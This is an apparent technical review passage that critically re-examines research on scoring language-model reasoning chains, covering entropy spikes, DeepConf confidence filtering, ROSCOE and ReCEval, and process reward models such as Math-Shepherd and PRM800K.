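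Average curves can't show whether individual chains are smooth, because jagged chains can average out to a smooth curve. Gwak and colleagues looked at single chains from Qwen3-8B and found that high-entropy steps did not distinguish correct chains from incorrect ones. For one AIME question, they list at least 15 such steps in a correct chain and 7 in an incorrect one.

Falling entropy also shows only that a model is settling on an answer, which may be wrong. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) examines when falling uncertainty about the answer goes with a rising probability of the right answer, using sixteen models with different kinds of training.

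### Choosing one chain out of five

In their main test, Gwak and colleagues sampled five chains per question and kept the one that scored best on a given measure. The problems came from the 2025 AIME, BRUMO and HMMT competitions (30 problems each) and from MinervaMath (272 university-level problems). They mainly compare their measures with self-certainty, which scores a chain by how far its token distributions are from uniform. The table gives accuracy averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations for the new measures. DeepSeek trained R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B on chains from its larger model R1.

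| Model, problems | All chains | Self-certainty | Fewest spikes | Most spikes | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 ± 0.06 | 0.27 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.00 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, BRUMO | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.39 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, HMMT | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
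| R1-Qwen-7B, Minerva | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.28 ± 0.00 |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.12 |
| R1-Llama-8B, BRUMO | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |
| R1-Llama-8B, HMMT | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| R1-Llama-8B, Minerva | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
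| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.00 | 0.70 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, BRUMO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, Minerva | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.02 |

The local measure did well. In ten of the twelve rows, the chain with the fewest spikes was right more often than the chain with the most, and the other two rows were ties. The measure also beat self-certainty in nine rows.

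The evidence for global unevenness is much weaker. The chain with the highest variance beat the one with the lowest in seven rows and lost in five. On HMMT with R1-Llama-8B, the most even chain was right 27% of the time, compared with 18% for the most uneven one. The claim holds on all four problem sets only for R1-Qwen-7B.

All of these differences are small in absolute terms. On the 30-problem sets, each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the local measure's lead over self-certainty on AIME with R1-Qwen-7B amounts to between one and two problems. On MinervaMath, the largest set, neither measure beat the average chain by more than about one percentage point.

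The standard deviations may also be too low. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, two of the three seeds have identical scores on all ten published measures, and the same is true of Qwen3-8B. Independent samples would be unlikely to match this closely, so some of these runs may have used the same chains. Even three independent runs would show only how much the results vary on the same 30 problems.

### Other thresholds, step boundaries and tasks

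Gwak and colleagues repeated the local test with thresholds from two to five standard deviations and report that the conclusions hold, but their results are less reassuring. At the original threshold of three, the smoother chain wins in seven of the twelve cases in the repeat, loses in three and ties in two. At thresholds of four and five, it loses in six cases each. The repeat uses one of the original seeds, but R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME with the smoothest chains is 0.40, while the main results give 0.57 for the same seed. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

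They also varied how they cut chains into steps. With fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, the smoothest and least smooth chains have identical accuracies in all nine cases. The 12-step minimum would explain this, because a chain needs more than 22,000 tokens to have 12 windows. If no chain has a spike, all chains tie and the test provides no evidence for the local measure. When they cut at words such as "Wait" and "But", the local measure won in seven of nine cases. However, the global result for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME reversed, with 0.43 for the most even chains and 0.27 for the most uneven.

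The results outside mathematics are more consistent. The two R1 models were tested on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and two parts of the US law school admission test. In all six cases, choosing the chain with the fewest spikes gave higher accuracy than choosing the one with the most, and choosing the chain with the highest variance gave higher accuracy than choosing the one with the lowest. The largest gain was for R1-Qwen-7B on the law test's logic games, where both measures raised accuracy from 0.55 for the average chain to 0.62. Elsewhere the change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of six. The paper gives no spread for these figures.

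Model size matters less than the paper suggests. On AIME, self-certainty beat both new measures for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and lost to both only for the 8-billion-parameter version. Sampling ten chains per question instead of five lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's least smooth chains from 0.63 to 0.53, but raised that of its smoothest chains only from 0.69 to 0.72. Average accuracy across chains was 0.68, so for this model a high spike count identified bad chains better than a low count identified good ones.

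Majority voting is the obvious alternative when several chains are available. With three chains per question on AIME, the smoothest chain matched or beat the vote for all three models (0.73 against 0.67 for Qwen3-8B), though three chains are very few for a vote. Gwak and colleagues also combined their ranking with a weighted vote, which changed only one of six results. As they define it, the combined method always picks the chain that already ranked first, because that chain has the largest weight.

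### Do spike counts grow with length?

The number of spikes is a raw count, not a rate per step. If changes in entropy followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them would lie beyond three standard deviations. A chain with 100 changes would then have 0.3 spikes on average, and an equally smooth chain with 1,000 changes would have 2.7. Qwen3-8B's chains on AIME can run to several hundred steps, so their length could affect the count considerably.

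Choosing the chain with the fewest spikes may often mean choosing a short one. The variance has a similar weakness, because a longer chain is more likely to contain an extreme step, which lowers the variance of the rescaled values. Comparing five chains for the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for the chains' length. Gwak and colleagues don't report how well picking the shortest of the five would have done. They do note that some wrong chains are short, so length can't fully explain every case.

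Their own examples fit the suspicion. The chain with the most spikes tries one pair of factors after another at great length and gets the right answer, while the chain with the fewest works through a simple divisibility problem.

Zhao provides better evidence, although it concerns entropy over sampled answers instead of tokens. In that study, entropy never rose in 81% of chains with up to three steps, compared with 65% of those with six or more. Accuracy still differed greatly with the number of rises. On MATH-500, 43% of chains with one rise were right, compared with 24% of those with two and 10% of those with three or more. Among chains with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise had almost no relation to correctness, which weakens the case for a measure that counts only unusually large changes.

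### The workshop paper and a re-test

Gwak and colleagues' workshop paper of October 2025, which used Qwen3-8B for its main results, reported mixed effects for local uniformity. Its strongest finding was for variance. On AIME, the chain with the highest variance was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the chain with the lowest variance and 69% for the chain chosen by self-certainty.

The mixed local results came from two other measures, the Gini coefficient and Shannon evenness. Both measure how equally the steps share the chain's total entropy, though a higher Gini coefficient means a less equal split. Shuffling the steps changes neither, so they cannot detect a jump between neighbouring steps. The workshop paper therefore neither supports nor contradicts the later finding about spikes.

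If anything, the two measures bear on the global claim, and the AIME results don't support it. On AIME, the more even chains did slightly better by both measures (68% against 66% for the Gini coefficient, and 68% against 64% for Shannon evenness). On HMMT, uneven chains did better by Shannon evenness, and neither kind did better by the Gini coefficient. Whether uneven chains are better seems to depend on how one measures unevenness.

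In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) re-tested the global claim on 60 GSM8K problems, with one chain per problem from each of six models, using each step's average surprisal instead of its entropy. According to their text, correct chains are more even than incorrect ones in ordinary instruction-tuned models and less even in the R1 models, which they attribute to reinforcement learning.

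Their numbers don't support that contrast. They define the gap as the variance of correct chains minus that of wrong ones. The gap is +0.020 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, and +0.013 and +0.014 for the two R1 models, so correct chains are less even in all three. However, they interpret the +0.020 as meaning that correct chains are more even. For the other instruction-tuned models, the gap is −0.029 at 0.5 billion parameters and close to zero at 3 and 7 billion. A later table gives +0.002 instead of +0.020 for the 1.5-billion model on what appears to be the same test.

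The explanation is also doubtful, because DeepSeek trained its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning, without a reinforcement learning stage. By the definition, the R1 results agree with the claim that uncertainty is spread less evenly over correct chains. But the larger R1 model got only 14 problems wrong, so its gap is between 46 correct chains and 14 incorrect ones, all from different questions.

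### Changing the profile on purpose

Gwak and colleagues attribute the difference between people and models to the fact that people are trying not to overload a listener, while a model writing a chain is only working something out. To test this, they asked two models to answer AIME problems as if explaining them to a listener.

The chains became less even overall, which is the opposite of what we should see if the explanation were right. Variance rose by about 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for R1-Qwen-7B. The chains did become smoother from step to step, with spike counts falling by 29% and 18% respectively.

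Both changes are in the direction that the selection tests associate with right answers, but accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.37 for R1-Qwen-7B. Each model produced three chains for each of 30 problems, so the drop is only three or four chains out of 90 and could be chance. Still, these results don't show that giving a chain a better profile makes its answer more likely to be right.

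Kalhan and colleagues intervened more directly by monitoring the variance while Qwen2.5-3B was writing and inserting a corrective phrase whenever it strayed from the target. Accuracy fell from 60% to 8%. They conclude that the natural pattern of information is essential to the model's reasoning, but they report no control using a neutral phrase, so the interruptions alone could have caused the drop.

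## Does the least confident stretch tell more than the average?

Spike counts measure sudden changes in uncertainty, whatever its level. DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses the level. A model can be confident almost everywhere in a chain and still go wrong at one point, and an average over thousands of tokens would hide that. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply where a model writes words such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and they believe such drops lead to later errors. But "wait" can also begin a successful correction, so it isn't obvious that the least confident stretch is the best guide to whether the answer is correct.

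### From token confidence to a score for the chain

Token confidence is the average of −log p over the k most probable next tokens. It is high when the model gives one token most of the probability, because the alternatives are then very improbable. DeepConf uses k = 20. A model that splits its probability evenly over 20 tokens scores 3.0, the lowest possible value. A model that puts 0.99 on one token and splits the rest evenly among the other 19 scores 7.2, and nearly all of that score comes from the 19 improbable tokens.

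Real chains can score much higher. By default, the published code stops a chain when its confidence falls below 17. At that score, the alternatives have a typical probability of about 2 in 100 million. The score can also be misleading, because a model that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens would score 6.9, nearly as much as the one that was 99% sure. Such flat distributions are probably rare, though.

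The global measure is the average token confidence over the whole chain. Fu and colleagues also call it self-certainty, after a measure that Kang, Zhao and Song proposed in 2025. The original version uses all V tokens in the vocabulary,

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ log(V p(t)),

which is the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's distribution.

To measure confidence locally, Fu and colleagues average token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and call the result group confidence. A chain's lowest group confidence is the score of its least confident window. Its bottom-10% score is the mean over the least confident tenth of its windows. Tail confidence is the average over the chain's last 2,048 tokens.

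Suppose three chains each consist of four separate windows (real windows overlap).

| Group scores, in order | Average | Lowest group | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17, 5 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 17, 17, 17 | 14 | 5 | 17 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The steady chain ranks last by average confidence but first by the confidence of its lowest group. Only the tail score distinguishes the chain whose confidence recovered from the one whose confidence collapsed at the end. If a chain has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the tail covers all of it, so the tail score equals the average.

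### Weighting and filtering a vote

DeepConf uses these scores in a weighted vote, adding each chain's score to the total for its answer. It can also filter the chains first, keeping only the most confident 10% or 90% for the vote.

Weighting alone can change very little. Suppose there are two candidate answers, right chains have an average confidence of 15, and wrong ones have 14. If a share π of the chains is right, the right answer wins when 15π > 14(1 − π), or when π is above 48.3%. A plain vote needs 50%. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight chains per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting, and the weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. (These methods did not include filtering or DeepConf's local scores.)

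Filtering is far more powerful. If only 40% of chains are right, the right answer can still win among the top tenth, as long as right chains are more than 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to be selected.

This is also why a score can separate right from wrong chains without improving a vote. If the majority is already right, better ranking adds nothing. A filter's result depends on which chains reach the top tenth, while AUROC counts every pair of right and wrong chains equally. Fu and colleagues plot the scores of right and wrong chains on the 30 problems of HMMT 2025 and conclude that the bottom-10% and tail scores separate the two groups better than the average does. They report no AUROC, and because the plots combine all 30 problems, the gap may partly reflect which problems were easy.

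### Giving every score the same filter

For each problem, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 chains with each of five open models. They drew 512 of these chains for each vote and averaged the accuracy over 64 draws. Averaging removes most of the chance variation from which chains are drawn, but it can't show whether the results would hold for other problems, and each competition has only 30.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the largest gains and losses. "Top 10%" means about 51 of the 512 chains voted.

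| Model, problems | Majority vote | Average, weights only | Average, top 10% | Lowest group, top 10% | Tail, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
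| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |

In the paper's main results, tail confidence leads average confidence by 14 points on HMMT 2025 with DeepSeek-8B, but nearly all of that gain comes from filtering. Those results filter the votes for local scores such as tail confidence, and only weight them for the average. The appendix shows that with the same filter, the average does slightly better than the tail.

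The appendix gives results for 23 combinations of model and problem set, with a mean accuracy of 83.0% for plain majority voting.

| Score | Weights only | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Whole-chain average | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Lowest group, 512-token window | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Lowest group, 1,024-token window | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Lowest group, 2,048-token window | 83.0 | 84.4 |
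| Bottom 10% of groups | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The lowest group's lead over the average is half a point, and it depends entirely on one combination, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, where filtering by the average did badly. Without that combination, both scores have a mean of 84.1%. Across all 23 combinations, the lowest group did better in 11, worse in 10 and the same in 2. Shorter windows also did worse than longer ones, though one would expect them to do better if brief lapses in confidence were the best clue to an error.

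*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with 512 chains per problem, four models and four competitions. Mean accuracy was 69.2% for majority voting, 69.8% for the average and 72.9% for the tail. This comparison may also be uneven, because it may have used the top-10% filter only for the tail. According to a caption, both scores had the filter, but the text mentions it only for the tail. On HMMT 2025 with DeepSeek's 8B model, the average got 70.0%, almost the same as Fu and colleagues' unfiltered result (69.9%) and far below their filtered one (84.3%).

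DeepConf gained little over majority voting on tasks where a model has to operate websites. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% success on WebArena-Lite for DeepConf's best variant, which used the whole-chain average, and 43.2% for majority voting.

### Ranking chains for the same problem

Iwase and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the scores separate right from wrong chains. They used the average, bottom-10% and tail scores as baselines for their own method, and computed AUROC only between chains for the same problem. The table gives the mean AUROC over their four sets of mathematics and science problems.

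| Model | Whole-chain average | Bottom 10% of groups | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The least confident stretch usually predicts correctness less well than the average does. The bottom-10% score beat the average in only 4 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, while the tail score, which covers the end of the chain, beat it in 18. None of these scores is a strong predictor, though, and even the tail's AUROC was above 0.7 in only 3 of the 20 combinations.

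One possible reason is that a model has more time to recover from an early lapse than from a late one. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that late peaks in uncertainty came before wrong answers more often than early peaks did.

Wang and colleagues score each chain by its average confidence plus β times the change in confidence from the first tenth of the chain to the last, so the score rewards growing confidence. In the vote, they multiply each answer's mean score by the square root of its number of chains, which gives large majorities less influence. Mean accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 72.9% for the tail. It was also 72.9% when they used ordinary vote counts instead of the square root, so the change in confidence may add little to the tail. The method also needs some labelled problems to choose β for each model.

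### Learning from the whole sequence

All of these scores use a fixed rule to reduce thousands of confidence values to one number. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small convolutional network, NeuralConf, to find a better rule. The network receives the confidences of up to the last 2,048 tokens in a chain, in order, but not the question or the text. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated the chains by answering 1,200 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, 128 times per question.

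On held-out questions, NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length on all three benchmarks, although the paper shows this only as curves. When the network was given only 64 tokens at a time, stretches near the end of the chain were generally the most informative.

The "geometry" in the title refers to how clearly right and wrong chains form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. Liu and colleagues measure this with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters to the distance between them, and find that better clustering is associated with a higher AUROC. This is expected because the network computes its score from the same representation.

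The AUROC covers chains from different questions, so the network may partly have learned what confidence looks like on easy questions. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested the network on the same benchmark each time, so it is unclear whether one trained on mathematics would work on anything else. In a separate test on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, both scores were only slightly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

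Better ranking made little difference to the votes.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Bottom 10% of groups, top 10% | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| Tail, top 10% | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Tail, top 90% | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| NeuralConf weights | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

With 300 test questions per benchmark, NeuralConf's gains over majority voting are about two questions on GSM8K, two on MMLU and one on MATH. Keeping only the top tenth of chains by tail confidence lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7 points. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to the small number of chains, since only about 13 of the 128 remained. They don't report a vote among 13 randomly chosen chains, which would show how much of the loss comes from the small number and how much from high confidence in wrong answers.

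### When the most confident chains are wrong

Filtering makes a vote less accurate when a model's most confident chains share a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues tested the lowest-group filter on 20 combinations of model and competition. Keeping the top 10% of chains raised accuracy in 12 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in 8, by up to 4.7. Keeping the top 90% was much safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

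For Ministral3-14B, confidence tended to be lower for correct chains than for incorrect ones on all four of Iwase and colleagues' problem sets, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.42 for the three scores. Reversing the ranking would give AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, but a user would need labelled chains from this model to know to reverse it.

Althoubi found a related reversal in Qwen3-8B with a linear model that predicts correctness from six signals. The log-probability of the answer's tokens had a weight of +0.13 with reasoning switched off and −0.18 with it on. The negative weight means that a higher probability predicts a lower chance of being correct when the other five signals are equal. This does not establish Althoubi's interpretation that confident answers are more often wrong when Qwen3-8B reasons. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the chain has already settled the answer, so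 the probability measures how firmly it did so.

Confidence scores can also favour chains that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a chain's confidence as the average probability of its least probable tenth of tokens. They had GPT-4o-mini rate four aspects of the reasoning, then averaged the ratings and rescaled them to 0 to 100. Among the most confident tenth of chains, Phi-4-Reasoning had slightly more right answers than a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (79.3% against 77.1%), but its reasoning scored only 69.7, against 88.5. Many of its confident chains contained a short solution followed by repetition. Repetition raises the confidence score because repeated text is easy to predict, and at the end of a chain it would raise tail confidence for the same reason.

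A given score also means different things on different tasks. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ranked wrong answers from several datasets by DeepConf's score and found that a large share of those from AIME were in the top quarter. This may be because mathematical notation is more predictable than ordinary prose. Whatever the reason, a fixed cut-off would accept more wrong answers on some tasks than on others.

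### Stopping a chain early

Even if local confidence is no more accurate than the average, it has the practical advantage of letting generation stop early. A chain's lowest group score cannot rise as the chain gets longer, so once it drops below the cut-off, the chain will fail the filter and there is no reason to complete it. An average can recover, so a low value partway through doesn't mean the finished chain will fail.

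For each problem, DeepConf first completes 16 chains and uses their lowest group scores to set the cut-off. The strict version sets it so that about 10% of chains would pass, and the lenient version so that about 90% would. The model then generates more chains, abandoning any that fall below the cut-off, until one answer has 95% of the vote weight or the total reaches 512.

Compared with a majority vote over 512 complete chains, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 4.4. The lenient version used 17% to 59% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by less than 2 points either way.

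Much of this saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, rather than from spotting weak chains. The majority vote in the comparison always used all 512 chains, even when they agreed almost from the start. Fu and colleagues separated the effects of the two stopping rules for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, where the majority vote used 200 million tokens. In the strict version, abandoning unconfident chains cut this to 140 million, and stopping at agreement cut it further to 66 million. In the lenient version, abandoning chains saved only about 6 million tokens, and stopping at agreement saved another 106 million.

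## Can a step be judged without the rest of the chain?

Low confidence shows, at best, where a model was unsure. To find out whether a step is wrong, a checker has to read it, and may also need the few earlier steps it relies on or even the whole chain. The more of the chain a checker needs, the less sense it makes to call step validity a local property.

### Scoring steps by their text

Early methods for checking chains of thought compared pieces of text. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorted the errors in model-written chains into nine types, such as arithmetic mistakes, repetition and missing steps, and proposed 18 scores to detect them. One group of scores matches individual steps with sentences of the question, a second compares longer texts as a whole, a third checks for contradictions, and a fourth measures grammar and fluency.

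For the matching scores, an encoder turns each step h and each sentence s of the question into a vector. The step's score depends on its closest sentence,

align(h) = (1 + max cos(h, s)) / 2,

and the average over all steps measures how well the chain sticks to the question. Such vectors capture topic better than exact values, so a step that misreads Leah's 32 chocolates as 23 would probably score about as high as a correct one. The main contradiction score finds the two steps that are most likely to contradict each other, according to a language-inference model, and subtracts that probability from 1.

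Prasad and colleagues' method, ReCEval, splits each step into premises and a conclusion. Its local check is the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. Its global check is 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts a sentence of the question or an earlier conclusion. A third score, informativeness, measures how much the step helps a trained model predict the chain's own answer. On each measure, the chain's score is the lowest score of any of its steps.

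In an example from Prasad and colleagues, a model was asked what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth and wrote that gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth. The conclusion does not follow from that premise alone, because the step never establishes that the Moon orbits Earth. The text supplied with the question states that moons orbit planets and that Earth is a planet, but the local check can't use text outside the step. Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser version of the check, which measures how much the premises help a model predict the conclusion.

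ReCEval was very good at finding errors that researchers had inserted into correct chains. Its scores had a correlation (Somers' D) of 0.89 with the presence of invented facts, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. For a yes-or-no label, D equals twice the AUROC minus 1, so these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.81. On chains that models had written for GSM8K, ReCEval's correlation with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.36, so the better of two chains got the higher score about 68% of the time. These ReCEval figures are on the high side because they come from whichever variant did best.

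Later checkers learned from labelled steps. ReasonEval, the trained checker from Xia and colleagues, gives each step separate scores for validity and redundancy.

### Reward models for answers and for steps

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a chain's final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds from GPT-4. The process model's training data, PRM800K, is still in use and contains about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions to competition problems. People labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one in a solution.

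The process model scores each step after the step's last token, using the question and everything written up to that point. The score is assigned to one step, but it is not strictly local because it does not depend on that step alone.

Using the process model to pick the best of 100 solutions gave the right answer on 72.9% of 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on the same set of solutions. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels, even when the outcome labels marked solutions with a right answer but an invalid step as wrong.

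Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the errors are independent. Others take the minimum, which can produce a different ranking.

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, each scored 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 20 steps, each scored 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The product ranks the short solution higher, although each of its steps scored lower. In practice, the choice between the product and the minimum hardly mattered. When Lightman and colleagues picked the best of 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems, the product gave the right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the minimum was slightly ahead (77.8% against 77.4%).

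### Step labels that depend on the final answer

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes labels automatically. A model completes the solution N times from each step. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. The soft label is almost the same quantity that Bachmann and colleagues call potential. The reward model still scores one step at a time, but its score now predicts the outcome of the whole solution.

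The label can be wrong in both directions. After the false step 32 + 42 = 84, a strong model may notice the mistake and still reach the correct answer, 39, so the step is labeled good. A valid step in a hard problem can be labeled bad because the model never reaches the correct answer from there.

Hard labels also become more lenient as N grows. If a bad step leaves a 10% chance of success, it passes 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight. In a test on 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. Soft labels do not become more lenient as N grows, but they are noisy when there are few completions. When the true chance is 50%, eight completions can easily give a label from 0.25 to 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count of successes in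 N trials rather than as the true probability.

Math-Shepherd worked well for choosing among solutions, scoring each one by its lowest-scoring step. With 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it selected a correct solution for 44.5% of 500 competition problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for majority voting.

In one published example, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18 and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, so the common difference d is −3 and the 13th term is −18. The outcome model preferred a solution that gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d, instead of 108 + 15d, and ends with −8. Math-Shepherd gave that step only 0.53. But the solution Math-Shepherd preferred, which reaches −18, has the sum printed as 108 + 30d, which is also wrong, and that step scored 0.85. This may be a misprint in the paper.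 Still, training on completions does little to lower a model's score for a mistake that does not prevent the right answer.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correct steps so that the answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. Human graders do not use "correct" this way, since they found invalid steps in half of the Omni-MATH solutions that had the right answer.

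*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on different labels. The first result below is the accuracy of the highest-scored of eight solutions, averaged over seven problem sets. The second is the F1 score for locating the first wrong step in ProcessBench.

| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Best of eight | First wrong step |
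|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Completions (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite having the least data, but slightly worse than the new completion labels for picking answers. On Omni-MATH, the model with the new completion labels found the first wrong step in only 12.1% of the flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of the flawless ones. None of the four models picked answers better than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

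Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the completions agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, so the two kinds of label disagreed about the location in most solutions. They also found that many existing reward models often give the lowest score in a solution to the step with the final answer. For such a model, taking the minimum over steps amounts to judging the answer.

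Training on one subject does not carry over easily to another. *VersaPRM* (2025) is a reward model for several subjects. In its training labels, a good step must fit the steps before it, but may correct an earlier mistake. *BioPRM* (2026) tested it on biological lab protocols, where its average precision for finding wrong steps (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 35%. BioPRM's own model, trained on protocols, reached 84%. For judging whole protocols, BioPRM's model was barely better than an outcome model (93.5% against 91.8%), so the step labels helped mostly with locating errors. It did worst on "state" errors, missing about half of them. If these errors concern the condition in which earlier steps left the materials, they cannot be seen in a step by itself.

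### Tracking the state of the reasoning

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published ARBOR, which is based on the view that whether a step is a mistake depends on what earlier steps have established. They applied it to chains from Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the model must work out who lives in which house from a list of clues. In the 24 Game, it must combine four numbers to make 24. In PlanBench, it must find a sequence of permitted actions, such as moving blocks, that reaches a goal.

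First, a language model (Qwen3.8-27B) parses each step. It labels the step as one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying, rejecting, committing to an answer, restating, or none of these. It also rewrites the content in a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become identical. By a lenient count, its labels were right for at least 89% of steps on each task, though Li and colleagues measured this on the same chains they had used to develop the parser.

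An ordinary program then replays the operations and builds a tree. Each node holds a result or hypothesis and everything established on the way to it, and each new hypothesis starts a new branch. At each node, the program can test whether a derived fact follows from the rules and the results so far, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a proposed answer is correct and complete. For ZebraLogic, the program has the puzzle's unique solution, and for PlanBench, it runs a planner.

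In the ZebraLogic chain whose step 88 repeats step 68, step 66 splits the puzzle into two cases. Step 86 abandons Case 2, although that case is still possible. Step 90 contradicts the assumption of Case 1, and step 112 rightly rejects that case, so the switch at step 113 is justified. A detector that looks for switching words such as "alternatively" flags both steps 86 and 113. A process reward model misses the contradiction at step 90 and flags the correct rejection of Case 1 at step 112.

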